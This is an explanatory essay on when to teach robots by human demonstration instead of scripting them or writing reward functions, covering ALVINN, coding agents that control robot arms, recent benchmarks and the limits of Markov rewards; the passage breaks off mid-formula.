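# Why and when to teach robots by human example instead of scripting them or writing reward functions

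## Three ways to tell a robot what to do

In imitation learning, also called learning from demonstration or programming by demonstration, a robot learns a skill from a teacher, usually a person, who shows it the task, corrects its attempts or judges them. The two alternatives are scripting and reinforcement learning. In scripting, a programmer writes out the robot's behaviour in advance. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a formula that scores what the robot does, and the robot finds high-scoring behaviour by trial and error. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) count imitation learning among the most widely used ways of training robots in practice in their Stanford textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*.

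A small household job shows how the three ways differ. A robot arm with a camera and a gripper has to move cups from a kitchen counter into a dish rack.

With a script, the programmer divides the job into modes (look for a cup, reach, grip, carry, lower, release) and specifies what switches the arm from one mode to the next. If the gripper closes on nothing, for example, the arm goes back to looking. Engineers call this kind of program a finite state machine. It has a finite set of modes, a list of events the robot can detect, and rules that give the next mode and command for each combination of mode and event. Even the parking gate that Gammelli and colleagues use as an example takes four modes, five events and three commands.

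With a reward function, the designer scores the outcome and doesn't specify the movements. The arm might get one point when a cup stands upside down in a free slot, lose ten if the cup breaks, and lose a fraction of a point for every second that passes. It tries different movements, clumsily at first and probably in a simulator, and keeps the ones that score well.

A person can teach a robot by guiding its arm to put twenty cups in the rack while it records the motion, or by watching it try and stepping in when a cup is about to hit a plate. The designer writes down neither the behaviour nor the criterion for judging it, so the robot has to work out what to do with the twenty-first cup from examples and feedback alone.

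### States, actions and total reward

All three methods produce a policy, the rule the robot uses to choose its next action from what it senses. The state, s, is the situation at a given moment. Gammelli and colleagues define it strictly as the smallest set of variables that, together with future commands, determines how the system will evolve. For the arm, this includes its joint angles and speeds, the positions of the cups and rack, and whether the gripper is holding anything. A cup hidden from the camera behind a bowl is still part of the state, so the robot often has to infer part of the state from its observations. The action, a, is the command sent to the motors. A policy, π, may assign one action to each state or give each possible action a probability, π(a | s).

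A trajectory, τ, is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on up to the last state, s_T. Its probability is a product:

p(τ) = p₀(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Here p₀ describes how the kitchen looks when the job begins, and p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) is the probability that action a₀ turns state s₀ into s₁. The kitchen and physics determine these factors, so only the π factors can be chosen.

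A reward function R(s, a) attaches a number to each state and action. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward:

J(π) = E [ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], summed over t = 0, 1, …, T − 1

The E stands for the average over all the trajectories the policy may produce. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and a single point for putting a cup in the rack, a policy that does so at step 100 gets a discounted reward of about 0.37, and one that does so at step 200 gets about 0.13. Because the policy is judged on its total reward, an action that scores nothing can still be useful. Moving a bowl out of the way may make it possible to score the point later, but the robot has to learn this from a reward that arrives many steps afterwards.

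The formula rests on the reward hypothesis, which *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) adopts from the reinforcement learning literature. It holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single number. Even if this is true, perhaps nobody could write down the formula for that number in a given kitchen. The paper points out that in teaching, the objective J often exists only in the teacher's head. The learning algorithm then minimises a substitute that it can compute from the teacher's input, such as the distance between the robot's action and the teacher's. The hope is that a small distance means a good J.

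Motion planning removes only part of the work of scripting, so it isn't really a fourth way to tell a robot what to do. The planner computes the arm's path, but Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues (2020) note in *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration* that the user must still specify goal locations and sequences of via points, the intermediate positions the arm must pass through. For the cups, someone has to decide which slot to use, that the cup goes in rim down, and that the gripper should first stop above the prongs so that the cup descends between them. If the family buys another rack, someone has to specify all this again. The planner also doesn't decide whether to fetch the next cup or pick up the one that has just fallen over. In a scripted robot, the programmer has to script that decision too.

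### What a teacher can supply

Teaching comes in two forms, which differ in who acts while the data are collected. With recorded demonstrations, the teacher does the task, and an algorithm then fits a policy to the recording. The algorithm may learn to predict the teacher's action from the state (behaviour cloning), or infer the reward function that the teacher seems to pursue and then maximise it (inverse reinforcement learning). In interactive teaching, the robot acts, the teacher responds, the policy changes, and the cycle repeats. Celemin and colleagues compare this with lessons between people. A few instructions are enough for opening a door or plugging in a phone charger, but learning tennis takes a coach who watches the stroke and corrects it. Interactive teaching also collects data in the states that the robot's own policy reaches. This matters because small errors compound and carry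 a robot into states its teacher never demonstrated.

A teacher has four kinds of input to give.

| Input | At the dish rack | What the robot gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The teacher steers the arm through the whole job | An action for every state along the way |
| Correction | The teacher turns the wrist as a cup comes down crooked | The right action for that state, or just the direction in which to change it |
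| Evaluation | The teacher says "good" or "bad" after a grasp | A score, with no alternative attached |
| Comparison | The teacher watches two attempts and picks the better | An ordering of the two, which may be a single bit |

Less informative feedback takes the teacher less effort to give, but the robot needs more data to learn from it. Telling the robot that an action was bad doesn't tell it which action would have been good, and Celemin and colleagues warn that one mistaken "bad" can take many later signals to undo. Comparing two attempts doesn't show which of the hundred decisions in the better one made it better. But people who could never steer the arm can often see which attempt handled the cups more gently. Dog trainers who use a clicker have long relied on this kind of judgment, teaching the animal with signals of approval instead of demonstrations.

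A person's evaluation and a reward function both put a number on behaviour, so they are easy to confuse. A reward function is a fixed formula over the current state and action. Human feedback may depend on everything the robot has done so far, comes only now and then, and can change as the teacher's idea of the task changes. Celemin and colleagues quote Knox and Stone, who call the formula's reward "informationally poor yet flawless" and the human's "rich yet flawed". The formula is flawless only in the sense that it returns exactly what its designer wrote, which may not be what the designer wanted.

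### From teach-by-showing to ALVINN

People programmed all the early robots by example, using a method called teach by showing, according to the textbook chapter *Robot programming languages and systems*. *Robot Programming* (Lozano-Perez, 1983) lists "guiding" as one of three broad kinds of robot programming. In guiding, the user leads the robot through the motions, and the robot stores them and plays them back. This works on an assembly line where every part lies in the same position, but it fails in a kitchen if a cup is ten centimetres from where it stood during teaching.

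Research on programming by demonstration studied how robots could generalise from the example. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), researchers at first wanted robots to learn the order of steps such as "pick", "move" and "place", and treated the motions between them as simple. In the late 1990s, they turned to the motions themselves.

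The best-known early success was a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van using images from a video camera and a laser range finder. Pomerleau, at Carnegie Mellon University, described it in *ALVINN* in 1988. He trained the network on 1,200 artificial road pictures. The program that drew them used the road's position in each picture to compute the correct turn, which would bring the van to the centre of the lane seven metres ahead. Short histories tend to say that the network learned by watching a human driver, but in 1988 that was still a hope for later. After training, the network came within two steps of the correct turn, on a scale of 45, for about 90 per cent of new artificial pictures. It also drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

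Two years on, Pomerleau, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, reported that he had done it. A person drove the van at about four miles per hour for some five minutes while the network, now much smaller, learned to reproduce the steering. It could then drive the road itself, including stretches that it had never seen, at up to twenty miles per hour, the van's top speed. (Osa and colleagues date ALVINN to 1988 but describe this later, smaller network, which may be how the two versions came to merge.)

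Pomerleau explained that copying the driver would not have been enough. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the network would get no examples of returning there after a mistake. It would also forget how to handle curves during a long straight stretch. He therefore had the software shift and rotate each camera image to make fourteen more, as if the van were elsewhere on the road, and calculate the right steering for each from the driver's steering. He also kept a varied set of 200 examples, including older ones. Even in this founding case of learning from a human, a formula supplied the steering angle for fourteen of every fifteen new examples.

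The network also struggled on a poorly marked dirt track with a ditch along one side. It learned to drive without trouble when the ditch was on its right, but swerved from side to side when driving the other way, because it had learned to steer mainly by the ditch, which was now on its left.

ALVINN is also early evidence that teaching a robot can save development time. In the 1988 paper, Pomerleau compared the network's half hour of training with the many months that Carnegie Mellon's vision and navigation groups had spent on algorithms and tuning to reach a similar level. The comparison somewhat favors the network because the half hour leaves out the work of building the generator for its artificial road pictures, and the hand-built system drove the same course twice as fast, though on a faster computer. Pomerleau judged that scene generators for multi-lane and off-road driving would have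 become prohibitively complex, which made a human driver the easier source of examples.

### The argument for teaching

Pomerleau's reasons for turning to a driver resemble the case that Ravichandar and colleagues make for the field as a whole. They call the choice of learning from demonstration compelling under three conditions:

1. Nobody can easily script the ideal behaviour.
2. Nobody can easily pose it as an optimisation problem, that is, as maximising a known reward function.
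3. Somebody can demonstrate it.

The first two premises depend on what "easily" means. If they mean that no script or reward function could exist, they are very hard to establish for any task. If they mean that writing one takes a lot of work, they are plausible for many tasks, but whether they hold depends on who is doing the work and with what tools, and they can stop being true when the tools improve. The argument is also comparative, so it gives a reason to prefer teaching where the alternatives take a lot of work, but it doesn't guarantee that teaching will succeed.

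Each premise can fail on its own. If the cups are all of one model, arrive at a fixed spot and go into a rack bolted to the table, a script is enough, however easy the job is to demonstrate. If the cups vary but all that matters is that each ends up rim down in a slot, a camera can check the result, so a reward function is feasible. Writing one gets harder if the owner also wants no clatter, no contact with the clean glasses and some room left for the big pan. Demonstration can be difficult even though almost anyone can put a cup in a rack by hand, because the robot needs an example that its own arm and gripper can follow. The demonstration premise is easier to satisfy if evaluations and comparisons also count as teaching, since a teacher may be able to recognise good behaviour without being able to produce it.

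Gammelli and colleagues make a similar argument and add a concern about safety. A reward function can produce behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted, and the trial and error of reinforcement learning can be costly or dangerous on a real machine that works near people.

Teaching can also make sense when a behavior is easy to script, because the person who knows what the robot should do may not know how to program. *Robot Learning from Human Teachers* (Chernova and Thomaz, 2014) gives the example of a new household robot whose owner expects it to load the dishwasher. Every home has its own layout and rules, such as never putting the knife with the red handle in the dishwasher, because it will rust. A programmer in the kitchen could script that rule in a minute, but the manufacturer doesn't know it, and the owner, who does, cannot program.

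The three premises do not show that a robot can reach some optimal behaviour only through a human, as advocates of teaching sometimes claim. They concern the effort of specifying a task, not the quality of the result. The closest claim in the older literature is weaker. *Survey: Robot Programming by Demonstration* (Billard, Calinon and colleagues, 2008) gives as its foremost reason for imitation that it shrinks the search, because the robot can start from a good solution it has observed or rule out a bad one. An arm that starts near a working grasp needs far fewer attempts than one that starts with random movements. But this does not mean that the robot could never have found the solution alone, and the solution it starts from may be only a local optimum, better than similar solutions but worse than a very different one. Ravichandar and colleagues say that a robot that learns from demonstrations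 alone is in fact limited by its teacher's abilities, and they suggest adding exploration to get past that limit. The claim is more plausible where "optimal" means whatever a particular person wants, because the standard is then the teacher's own preference.

Most of the engineering remains after someone decides to teach a robot by example. Osa and colleagues divide this work into six questions, which apply to the cups as follows.

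1. **Why and when should one use imitation learning?** For cups of many shapes in a crowded rack, perhaps; for identical cups on a conveyor, probably not.
2. **Who should demonstrate?** One careful person, or several who stack their racks differently.
3. **How should one record the demonstrations?** By guiding the arm, by driving it remotely, or by filming a human hand.
4. **What should the robot imitate?** The angle of the cup matters. The teacher's pause to answer the phone does not.
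5. **How should one represent the policy?** As a sequence of named steps, as a trajectory, or as a direct mapping from states to actions.
6. **How should the robot learn the policy?** The choice of algorithm depends closely on the answer to the fifth question.

Gammelli and colleagues use a similar list but begin by asking more bluntly whether imitation learning is the right approach at all. They give two cases in which it may not be. If attempts are easy to make, for instance because a good simulator exists, reinforcement learning may do better. And if the expert performs the task badly or inconsistently, the robot may never reach the performance its designers want.

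## Behaviour that cannot be scripted

Ravichandar and colleagues' first condition for teaching a robot by example is that nobody can easily script what it should do. This can mean that the task has too many cases to list, that people who can do it cannot explain how, that nobody can predict the physics well enough, or that a programmer could script it but it would cost too much. The difference matters because a new tool can remove one of these obstacles and leave the others. Language models that write and run robot programs are such a tool, and they improved very quickly in 2026.

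### Four obstacles to a script

Suppose ten features of a kitchen matter to a robot that clears the counter, such as the shape of the cup, its material, how full the rack is and where the light comes from. If each feature can take five values, the robot may face 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 different situations. A programmer who spent one minute on each would need about 81 working years.

This is a worst case, though, because good programs don't list every situation. If no feature changes what the robot should do about another, fifty rules are enough, one for each value. If the features interact only in pairs, the programmer needs at most 1,125 rules (45 pairs with 25 combinations each). A single formula covers every value of a quantity such as the height of a cup. The number of rules becomes very large only when many features interact at once.

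A harder problem is that the programmer has to think of the ten features in advance. In Berman, Ilie and colleagues' *Claude plays robotics* (2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, a language model had to walk a four-legged robot to a table marked with a blue X. The robot happened to start out facing a glass door. The model saw the table's reflection in the glass and sent the robot charging at the door, and the researchers had to stop it. Few programmers would have put reflections on their list, and the model, which had no list, also failed to account for them.

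The second obstacle is know-how that people have but cannot put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. In his best-known example, a cyclist who begins to tip steers into the fall. For a given tilt, the curvature of the turn must be proportional to 1/v², where v is the speed, so doubling the speed quarters the curvature needed. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and learning it doesn't help anyone to ride.

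Polanyi stated the rule for balancing a bicycle, and a computer can work out the curve many times a second, though a child riding one cannot. The bicycle therefore doesn't show that a machine must learn such skills by example, as people often think. Tacit knowledge is an obstacle for programmers who rely on asking experts what they do, but they may be able to avoid it by studying the bicycle instead. The argument supports teaching by example only for skills where nobody has found a substitute for the expert's own method.

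Physics can also make a task hard to script. A rigid cup's position and orientation take six numbers to describe, but a towel modelled as a grid of 30 by 50 points takes 4,500, and the camera sees only the top layer. Contact is hard to predict because a film of water can determine whether a plate stays in the gripper or slides out, with little in between. A script can sometimes measure instead of predicting. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot whose grippers close until they meet resistance, up to a force limit, so nobody has to specify a cup's width. Scripting fails when the physics is hard to predict and no such simple measurement is enough to determine what the robot should do next.

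The remaining obstacle is cost. No manufacturer can afford to send a programmer to every customer to add rules like Chernova and Thomaz's about the red-handled knife, and to send one again when the customer buys new knives. Unlike the other three obstacles, this one depends entirely on the current cost of programming.

### A weld, a towel and a stranger's kitchen

Three jobs show how differently the obstacles fall.

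| Obstacle | Weld along a known seam | Folding a towel | A stranger's kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many cases | No. Clamps hold every part in the same place | Partly. A dropped towel hardly ever lies the same way twice | Yes. Nobody can list the contents in advance |
| Unspoken know-how | Partly. Engineers turn the welder's feel into settings for speed and current | Yes. People pinch and smooth without thinking about it | Partly. Much of it is common sense that people could state but never do |
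| Unpredictable physics | Hardly. The same metal and heat give nearly the same result | Yes | For wet plates and plastic bags, but not for a dry cup |
| Cost | No. Thousands of parts share one program | Less for a laundry than for a family | Yes. Every home has its own rules |

Welding is hard to understand, even though it looks easy in this table. Molten metal is difficult to simulate, and good welders have plenty of skill that isn't recorded in any manual. Factories succeed with scripts because they remove the variation before the robot starts. Engineers clamp the parts, buy steel to one specification, keep the lighting constant and put up a fence to keep people out. If they hold eight of ten features constant, the number of possible situations falls from nearly ten million to 25.

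Removing variation also avoids most of the trouble with physics and know-how. Engineers can weld a few dozen test pieces and repeat the settings that worked, without any theory of why they work. The clamps and test pieces are expensive, but a production run of 100,000 parts covers the cost. A home has no production run to cover it, and a family would not accept clamps on its crockery. The success of scripts in factories is therefore weak evidence that they would work in homes, where the program would have to handle the variation that factories remove.

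### How a coding agent moves a cup

A coding agent is a language model that writes a program, runs it, looks at what happened and writes more. Researchers call its use on robots "code as policy". Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, published in March, built a set of simulated tasks for testing such agents. If the task were to pick up a blue cup, the agent would go through roughly these steps:

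1. It reads the instruction and the documentation of the functions it may call, for example for finding objects, planning a motion and closing the gripper.
2. It writes a short Python program. The program passes the words "blue cup" to a vision model, which returns the pixels that belong to the cup.
3. The program turns one of these pixels into a position in the room.
4. It passes that position to a solver, which computes joint angles that would bring the gripper there, and to a planner, which checks that the arm won't hit anything on the way.
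5. The arm moves, and the gripper closes.
6. The agent reads the program's printed output and error messages. In some set-ups it also gets a new picture, or a description of what has changed.
7. If the gripper is empty, the agent writes another program. Nobody puts the cup back, so the agent has to carry on from wherever the last attempt left it.

The third step is ordinary geometry. Ge and colleagues give it as

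p = R (d K⁻¹ u) + t

Here u is the pixel, written as (column, row, 1), and d is the depth that the camera measures there. K holds the camera's focal length and image centre, and R and t are the camera's orientation and position in the room. If the focal length is 600 pixels and the image centre is at column 320, row 240, then a cup at column 400, row 300 and a depth of 0.9 metres lies (400 − 320) / 600 × 0.9 = 0.12 metres to the right of the camera's axis and 0.09 metres below it. R and t then convert this position into room coordinates so that the arm can reach for the cup, all without a human demonstration.

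Fu and colleagues tested twelve models on seven tasks, such as stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object from one arm to another, running 100 trials of each task in each set-up. For comparison, seven of the researchers, each with at least two years' experience of programming robots, wrote scripts using the same functions. After debugging, these scripts succeeded in 88.5 per cent of trials, so scripting works well for tidy tasks on a table. No model matched that rate with a program written in a single attempt.

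The models did best when they could call functions in which a person had already solved much of the problem, and their success fell as Fu and colleagues replaced these with the elementary functions inside them. Some of the agent's apparent skill therefore came from the person who wrote the functions. Feedback made up for much of the loss, and agents that could read their programs' output and try again usually did better. Adding raw camera images made them worse, while a written description of what had changed helped most. With such aids and several models drafting code in parallel, the team's own agent matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*.

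These were models from 2024 and 2025. In September 2026, *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues) tested agents with less help, giving them no depth camera, separate vision model, ready-made grasps or demonstrations. The agents had to pick out matching points in the pictures and work out for themselves where things were. Nine combinations of model and software each made three attempts at 25 simulated two-armed tasks, and 184 of the 675 attempts (27 per cent) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 2.7 per cent for the weakest combination to 73.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solved 22 of the 25 tasks at least once. The runner-up reached 49.3 per cent.

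Failed agents often misjudged an alignment, lost hold of the object or stopped because they misclassified the task as complete. The benchmark uses one fixed scene per task, so it measures whether an agent can write a working policy at all and provides little evidence of how a policy would perform across the nearly ten million kitchens.

### Programs fixed in advance against decisions on the spot

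Unlike scripts, the programs of most recent agents aren't fixed before the robot starts. Two studies from September 2026 compared using the same language model with and without fixing the program in advance.

Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, let an agent control a real robot arm throughout each task, looking, calculating and writing new code as it went. With GPT-6 Astra as the agent, it succeeded in at least 80 per cent of trials in seven of eight set-ups, which included flipping dice to a given number, throwing an object at a target and building towers from a picture. They also tested ASPIRE, in which an agent improves a program in simulation and on the real robot, then freezes it. The frozen program for building a pyramid of blocks worked in 25 of 25 simulated trials but only one of ten real ones. The program for fitting two pairs of parts together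 worked in 25 of 25 simulated trials and two of five real ones. The agent that kept deciding as it worked built all ten pyramids and completed all five assemblies. Jia and colleagues adapted ASPIRE to their robot themselves, which may have put it at some disadvantage, but the gap is very large.

In one of their longer runs, the arm set down a tube and the tube fell over. The agent tried picking it up with the gripper tilted by 15 degrees, lowered it again, drew back and checked that it was upright. Whoever wrote a fixed program for this task would have had to foresee the fall and script the recovery. The run took 48.6 minutes, and the agent spent more than two thirds of that time planning and reasoning.

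Ge and colleagues' system, URAI, divides the work between two models. A programming agent writes tools before the test, and the researchers then freeze them. The thirteen general tools include ones for picking and placing, pouring, sweeping and pushing a button. Each carries out a complete motion, so one call to the pick-and-place tool covers the approach, grasp, transfer, release and retreat. During the task, an execution agent looks at the pictures, chooses a tool and a point in the image, waits for the motion to finish and looks again.

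Four language models served as execution agents on five simulated tasks: pouring a liquid, pouring balls, folding clothes, swapping two blocks and stacking three. Each model had five episodes per task with each way of controlling the robot, or 100 episodes per control method. The models succeeded in 18.0 per cent of episodes when they moved the fingertips directly and 53.0 per cent when they used the tools. More than half of that gain comes from block-swapping, where successes rose from 0 of 20 to 19 of 20. The tools for that task included a routine for placing a block on a pad, which is nearly the whole task. Without block-swapping, the success rates are 22.5 per cent with direct control and 42.5 per cent with the tools.

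In the comparison most relevant to scripting, two of the models each wrote one program per episode, using the same tools, and the program then ran without the model. These programs succeeded in 24 per cent of episodes, against 56 per cent when the same models decided what to do after each motion. Before writing the program, the model had inspected the scene, measured distances and rehearsed the tools without moving the robot. Each program had to handle only one scene, which the model had already seen, so the number of possible situations cannot explain the failures. The program could take new measurements and branch on them, but it had no vision model to interpret unexpected results, and the model that wrote it had not foreseen every way a motion might go wrong.

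When researchers made coding agents write true scripts, the scripts mostly failed, so the results do not really refute the premise that some behaviour resists scripting. They do weaken the next step of the argument, that a person must therefore demonstrate the behaviour. An agent that chooses its next action after every motion is a third option, which hardly existed when Ravichandar and colleagues were writing.

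The comparison with learned robot policies is less clear. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, using the tools, averaged 60.0 per cent, while the best learned policy on the public leaderboard for the same five tasks averaged 58.1 per cent. The protocols differ, and the gap amounts to about half an episode out of the model's 25. Without the block-swapping task, for which Ge and colleagues first had to repair a sticking button in the simulator, the learned policy leads by 63.0 to 55.0 per cent. The two approaches are about level on this small set of tasks, which is remarkable for a model that received no robot training data from the researchers.

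### Cloth, crockery and direct control

The programs and agents in that study were particularly poor at folding clothes. The programs fixed in advance never managed it, and the agents managed it in 3 of 20 episodes with tools and 4 under direct control. The three best learned policies on the leaderboard succeeded in 73 to 80 per cent of their attempts.

At first, the pick-and-place tool rejected every attempt to grip the shirt because it treated the shirt as a large rigid object. One of the researchers then guided the programming agent through seven revisions in plain language, much as a teacher corrects a pupil. With the finished tool, a person who chose where to grip by clicking on the picture succeeded in 4 of 5 attempts, while the agents succeeded in 5 of 40. Two of the stronger agents usually failed because they aimed for the very tip of the sleeve and the fingers closed on nothing.

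The person knew where to take hold and the models did not. This looks like Polanyi's tacit knowledge, but some know-how is unspoken only because nobody has had a reason to say it, and perhaps somebody only needed to tell the models to "pinch further in". There is a similar case from a simulated contest called RoboColiseum. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report, describes a model that recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too clumsily to lift it. After a hint to hold the handles, the model lifted the pot with both arms.

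Other results for cloth are much better. GPT-6 Astra, using a different set of tools, scored 72 per cent on the same simulated folding task, and with Ge and colleagues' tools it folded a real shirt in eight of ten trials. Jia and colleagues' agent folded a towel in all five trials when it could make the folds one after another, although this took 50.8 minutes on average and cost about $24 in model fees. When both arms had to fold at once, it succeeded in three of five. In both cases, the agent had a video of a person folding the towel, so a human example still defined the task. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to unfold a T-shirt and tie a knot in a test of sixteen tasks on real two-armed robots, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). Earlier models had failed in all 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2 per cent over the sixteen tasks,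 compared with 19.6 per cent for its predecessor two months before.

The results also depend heavily on how the model connects to the robot. Berman and colleagues reported in July that models which steered a simulated arm directly, one small movement at a time, completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. Part of the trouble was that the models couldn't tell where things were, because the best model's success on ten of the tasks rose from 6 to 32 per cent when it was given a pointer to move over the gripper camera's picture, which reported what was at that spot and how far away it was.

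All the language models did far better when they supervised a vision-language-action model, a network that other researchers had trained mostly on demonstrations. Most of the improvement came from the network, since it did better alone on the standard tasks than under any language model. The language models too often overrode motions that would have worked. They did help on three new tasks that the network could not do at all by itself, and the strongest language model solved a fair share of these.

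Newer models do better, but only on some tasks. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) is a benchmark that gave each model five practice episodes per task with a simulated humanoid. The model could keep only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It played every melody on a toy piano, got every sum right on an abacus and fitted every part at a conveyor belt. But handling household objects, such as the cups on the kitchen counter, is still among the harder tasks. All the models together put a dish in a dishwasher rack in only five of 90 episodes, and none got a single piece of laundry into a washing machine.

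Results on physical robots are similarly uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 out of 100 on a set of tasks for real arms, and the testers are already adding harder ones, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, a blog post from the data company Toloka, Toropov (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at selecting objects 90 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a conventional control program. When the model could only choose among predefined motions from a text description, it succeeded 25 per cent of the time on an easier test. On the hardest tasks of another real-robot benchmark, the best language model finishes about one in ten, and each success takes roughly 30 minutes and costs about $115, according to *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), a report by Playground, a company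 that evaluates robots. In Playground's index, general language models now hold the first two places, ahead of every system built specially for robots.

### What lies beneath the tools

A coding agent still depends on teaching, because several of the parts it relies on are themselves learned.

Moving the arm to a chosen point requires no learning. Fu and colleagues gave their agents solvers and planners that engineers had written by hand using geometry.

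Seeing is different because the vision models in *CaP-X* learned to pick out objects by training on very large collections of pictures, many of which people had labelled. Lyu and colleagues show that a strong general model can do this instead, but that model had learned from text, code and images that people made. These are human examples of a sort, though nobody produced them to teach a robot.

Robots usually learn balance and walking from reward. A humanoid needs about 83 commands a second to correct its posture, according to Berman and colleagues, whose language models could issue fewer than one every two seconds. None of the models could write or train a controller that got a fallen humanoid to its feet, either. Companies therefore put a learned controller beneath the language model. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how thousands of simulated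 copies of the company's humanoid learned to walk by trial and error, collecting years of practice in a few hours.

Demonstrations help most with delicate manipulation. The designer of a well-known set of challenges for humanoid robots had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch. The company that solved these tasks used only cameras, he told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. A person steered the robot through each task hundreds of times, and a model learned from the recordings. This is strong evidence for teaching by demonstration when the physics is too hard to write down, since neither the teacher nor the engineers had to know the friction of peanut butter.

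Playground believes that AI companies now train their language models specifically to control robots, though its public results are not enough to confirm this. Across 21 models, Playground found that those better at programming were usually better at controlling robots too, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 382 points higher at robot control than its programming scores predict. On Playground's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a rival by ten. If companies do train models for robots, they might use demonstrations, trial and error in simulation, or both.

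Imitation learning can also use demonstrations from an AI agent instead of a person. Jia and colleagues recorded 5,658 successful simulated runs by GPT-6 Astra and trained a much smaller model to reproduce them. On one benchmark of tasks that were not in the training data, the small model's score rose from 0.8 to 57.5 per cent.

### Which obstacles remain

The number of cases a robot may face is still a good argument against a program fixed in advance, but it has become a weak argument for demonstrations and may even count against them. A robot that has learned from examples has trouble with cases the examples left out. Ge and colleagues cite leaderboard results from tests in which a simulator rearranges the objects at random. Policies trained on robot data typically kept between 12 and 16 per cent of their former success, while GPT-6 Astra, which chose its motions with a set of tools, kept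 87 per cent.

Unspoken know-how is a smaller obstacle to scripting than Polanyi's followers tend to assume. Language models have learned a good deal of it from what people have written, and a hint can supply more. The rest is mostly manual skill, such as knowing how hard to press and where to pinch, which is difficult to separate from the physics of the task.

Difficult physics is the most persistent obstacle to scripting. It explains why cloth was so hard for agents with tools that handle rigid blocks well, and why dedicated policies are still ahead in manipulation that takes more than picking up and putting down. In the RoboColiseum contest, four leading language models beat such policies at following instructions and judging space, but all four lost to one of the policies at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. However, the limit is moving so fast that anyone who cited the knot or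 the T-shirt as something only a taught robot could do would have been wrong within weeks.

Agents can write robot programs cheaply, but having an agent control the robot as it works is expensive. In Jia and colleagues' comparison, preparing the frozen pyramid program cost about $78, after which it ran without model fees, while the agent that decided as it went cost about $12 per pyramid. If the frozen program had been reliable, it would have been cheaper from the seventh pyramid on. A factory repeats the same task all day, so it will go on using scripts, and may well have agents write them. In a home, the owner of the red-handled knife no longer needs a programmer or a demonstration to teach the robot that rule, but still has to tell the agent, which should take one sentence.

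## Objectives that are hard to write as a reward function

To train a robot by trial and error, a designer has to turn what the owner wants into a numerical reward. Ravichandar and colleagues' second condition for teaching by example is that this is hard to do. It can be hard because no reward function of the usual form expresses the objective, because the designer writes the wrong function by mistake, or because the designer knows what to reward but the robot has no way to measure it. A human teacher helps much more with some of these difficulties than with others, and engineers have other remedies for all of them.

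### Goals that no sum of rewards can express

In the formula for total reward, R(s, a) is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened before. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that Markov rewards cannot express every goal, although the reward hypothesis holds that maximising a sum of rewards can.

For example, suppose a robot is putting two cups in a rack, and the owner wants both handles to point the same way but doesn't mind whether that is left or right. The state records only which cup the robot is holding. A Markov reward then consists of four numbers: L₁ and R₁ for turning the first cup's handle left or right, and L₂ and R₂ for the second.

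| First handle | Second handle | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | L₁ + L₂ | Yes |
| Right | Right | R₁ + R₂ | Yes |
| Left | Right | L₁ + R₂ | No |
| Right | Left | R₁ + L₂ | No |

Left-left beats left-right only if L₂ is larger than R₂, but right-right beats right-left only if R₂ is larger than L₂. No numbers satisfy both conditions, and discounting doesn't help because it multiplies L₂ and R₂ by the same factor.

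Abel and colleagues' smallest example has the same structure, except that the robot must choose a different action in each of two states. DeepMind (2021) illustrated the result with a robot that has to go all the way round a grid, in either direction. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies for small artificial environments, 200 sets at a time, and nearly every setting produced some sets that no Markov reward could express. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the fewer sets a reward could express.

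They also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. But the algorithm needs a list of the acceptable policies and an exact model of the environment, and a designer who had those would hardly need reinforcement learning. More important for robots, they show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments and still have none that works in all of them. A manufacturer that ships one reward function to every customer could face this problem, even if its engineers could write a good one for any single customer's kitchen.

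Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, where a history is everything that happens from start to finish, or between gambles over histories. If the preference meets four classic conditions of rational choice, there is a utility u(h) that gives every history h a number, and the person prefers whatever has the higher expected utility. It is then easy to construct a reward that depends on everything that has happened so far: at each step, the robot gets the increase in utility. For a Markov reward, the preference must meet a fifth condition, which comes down to

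u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

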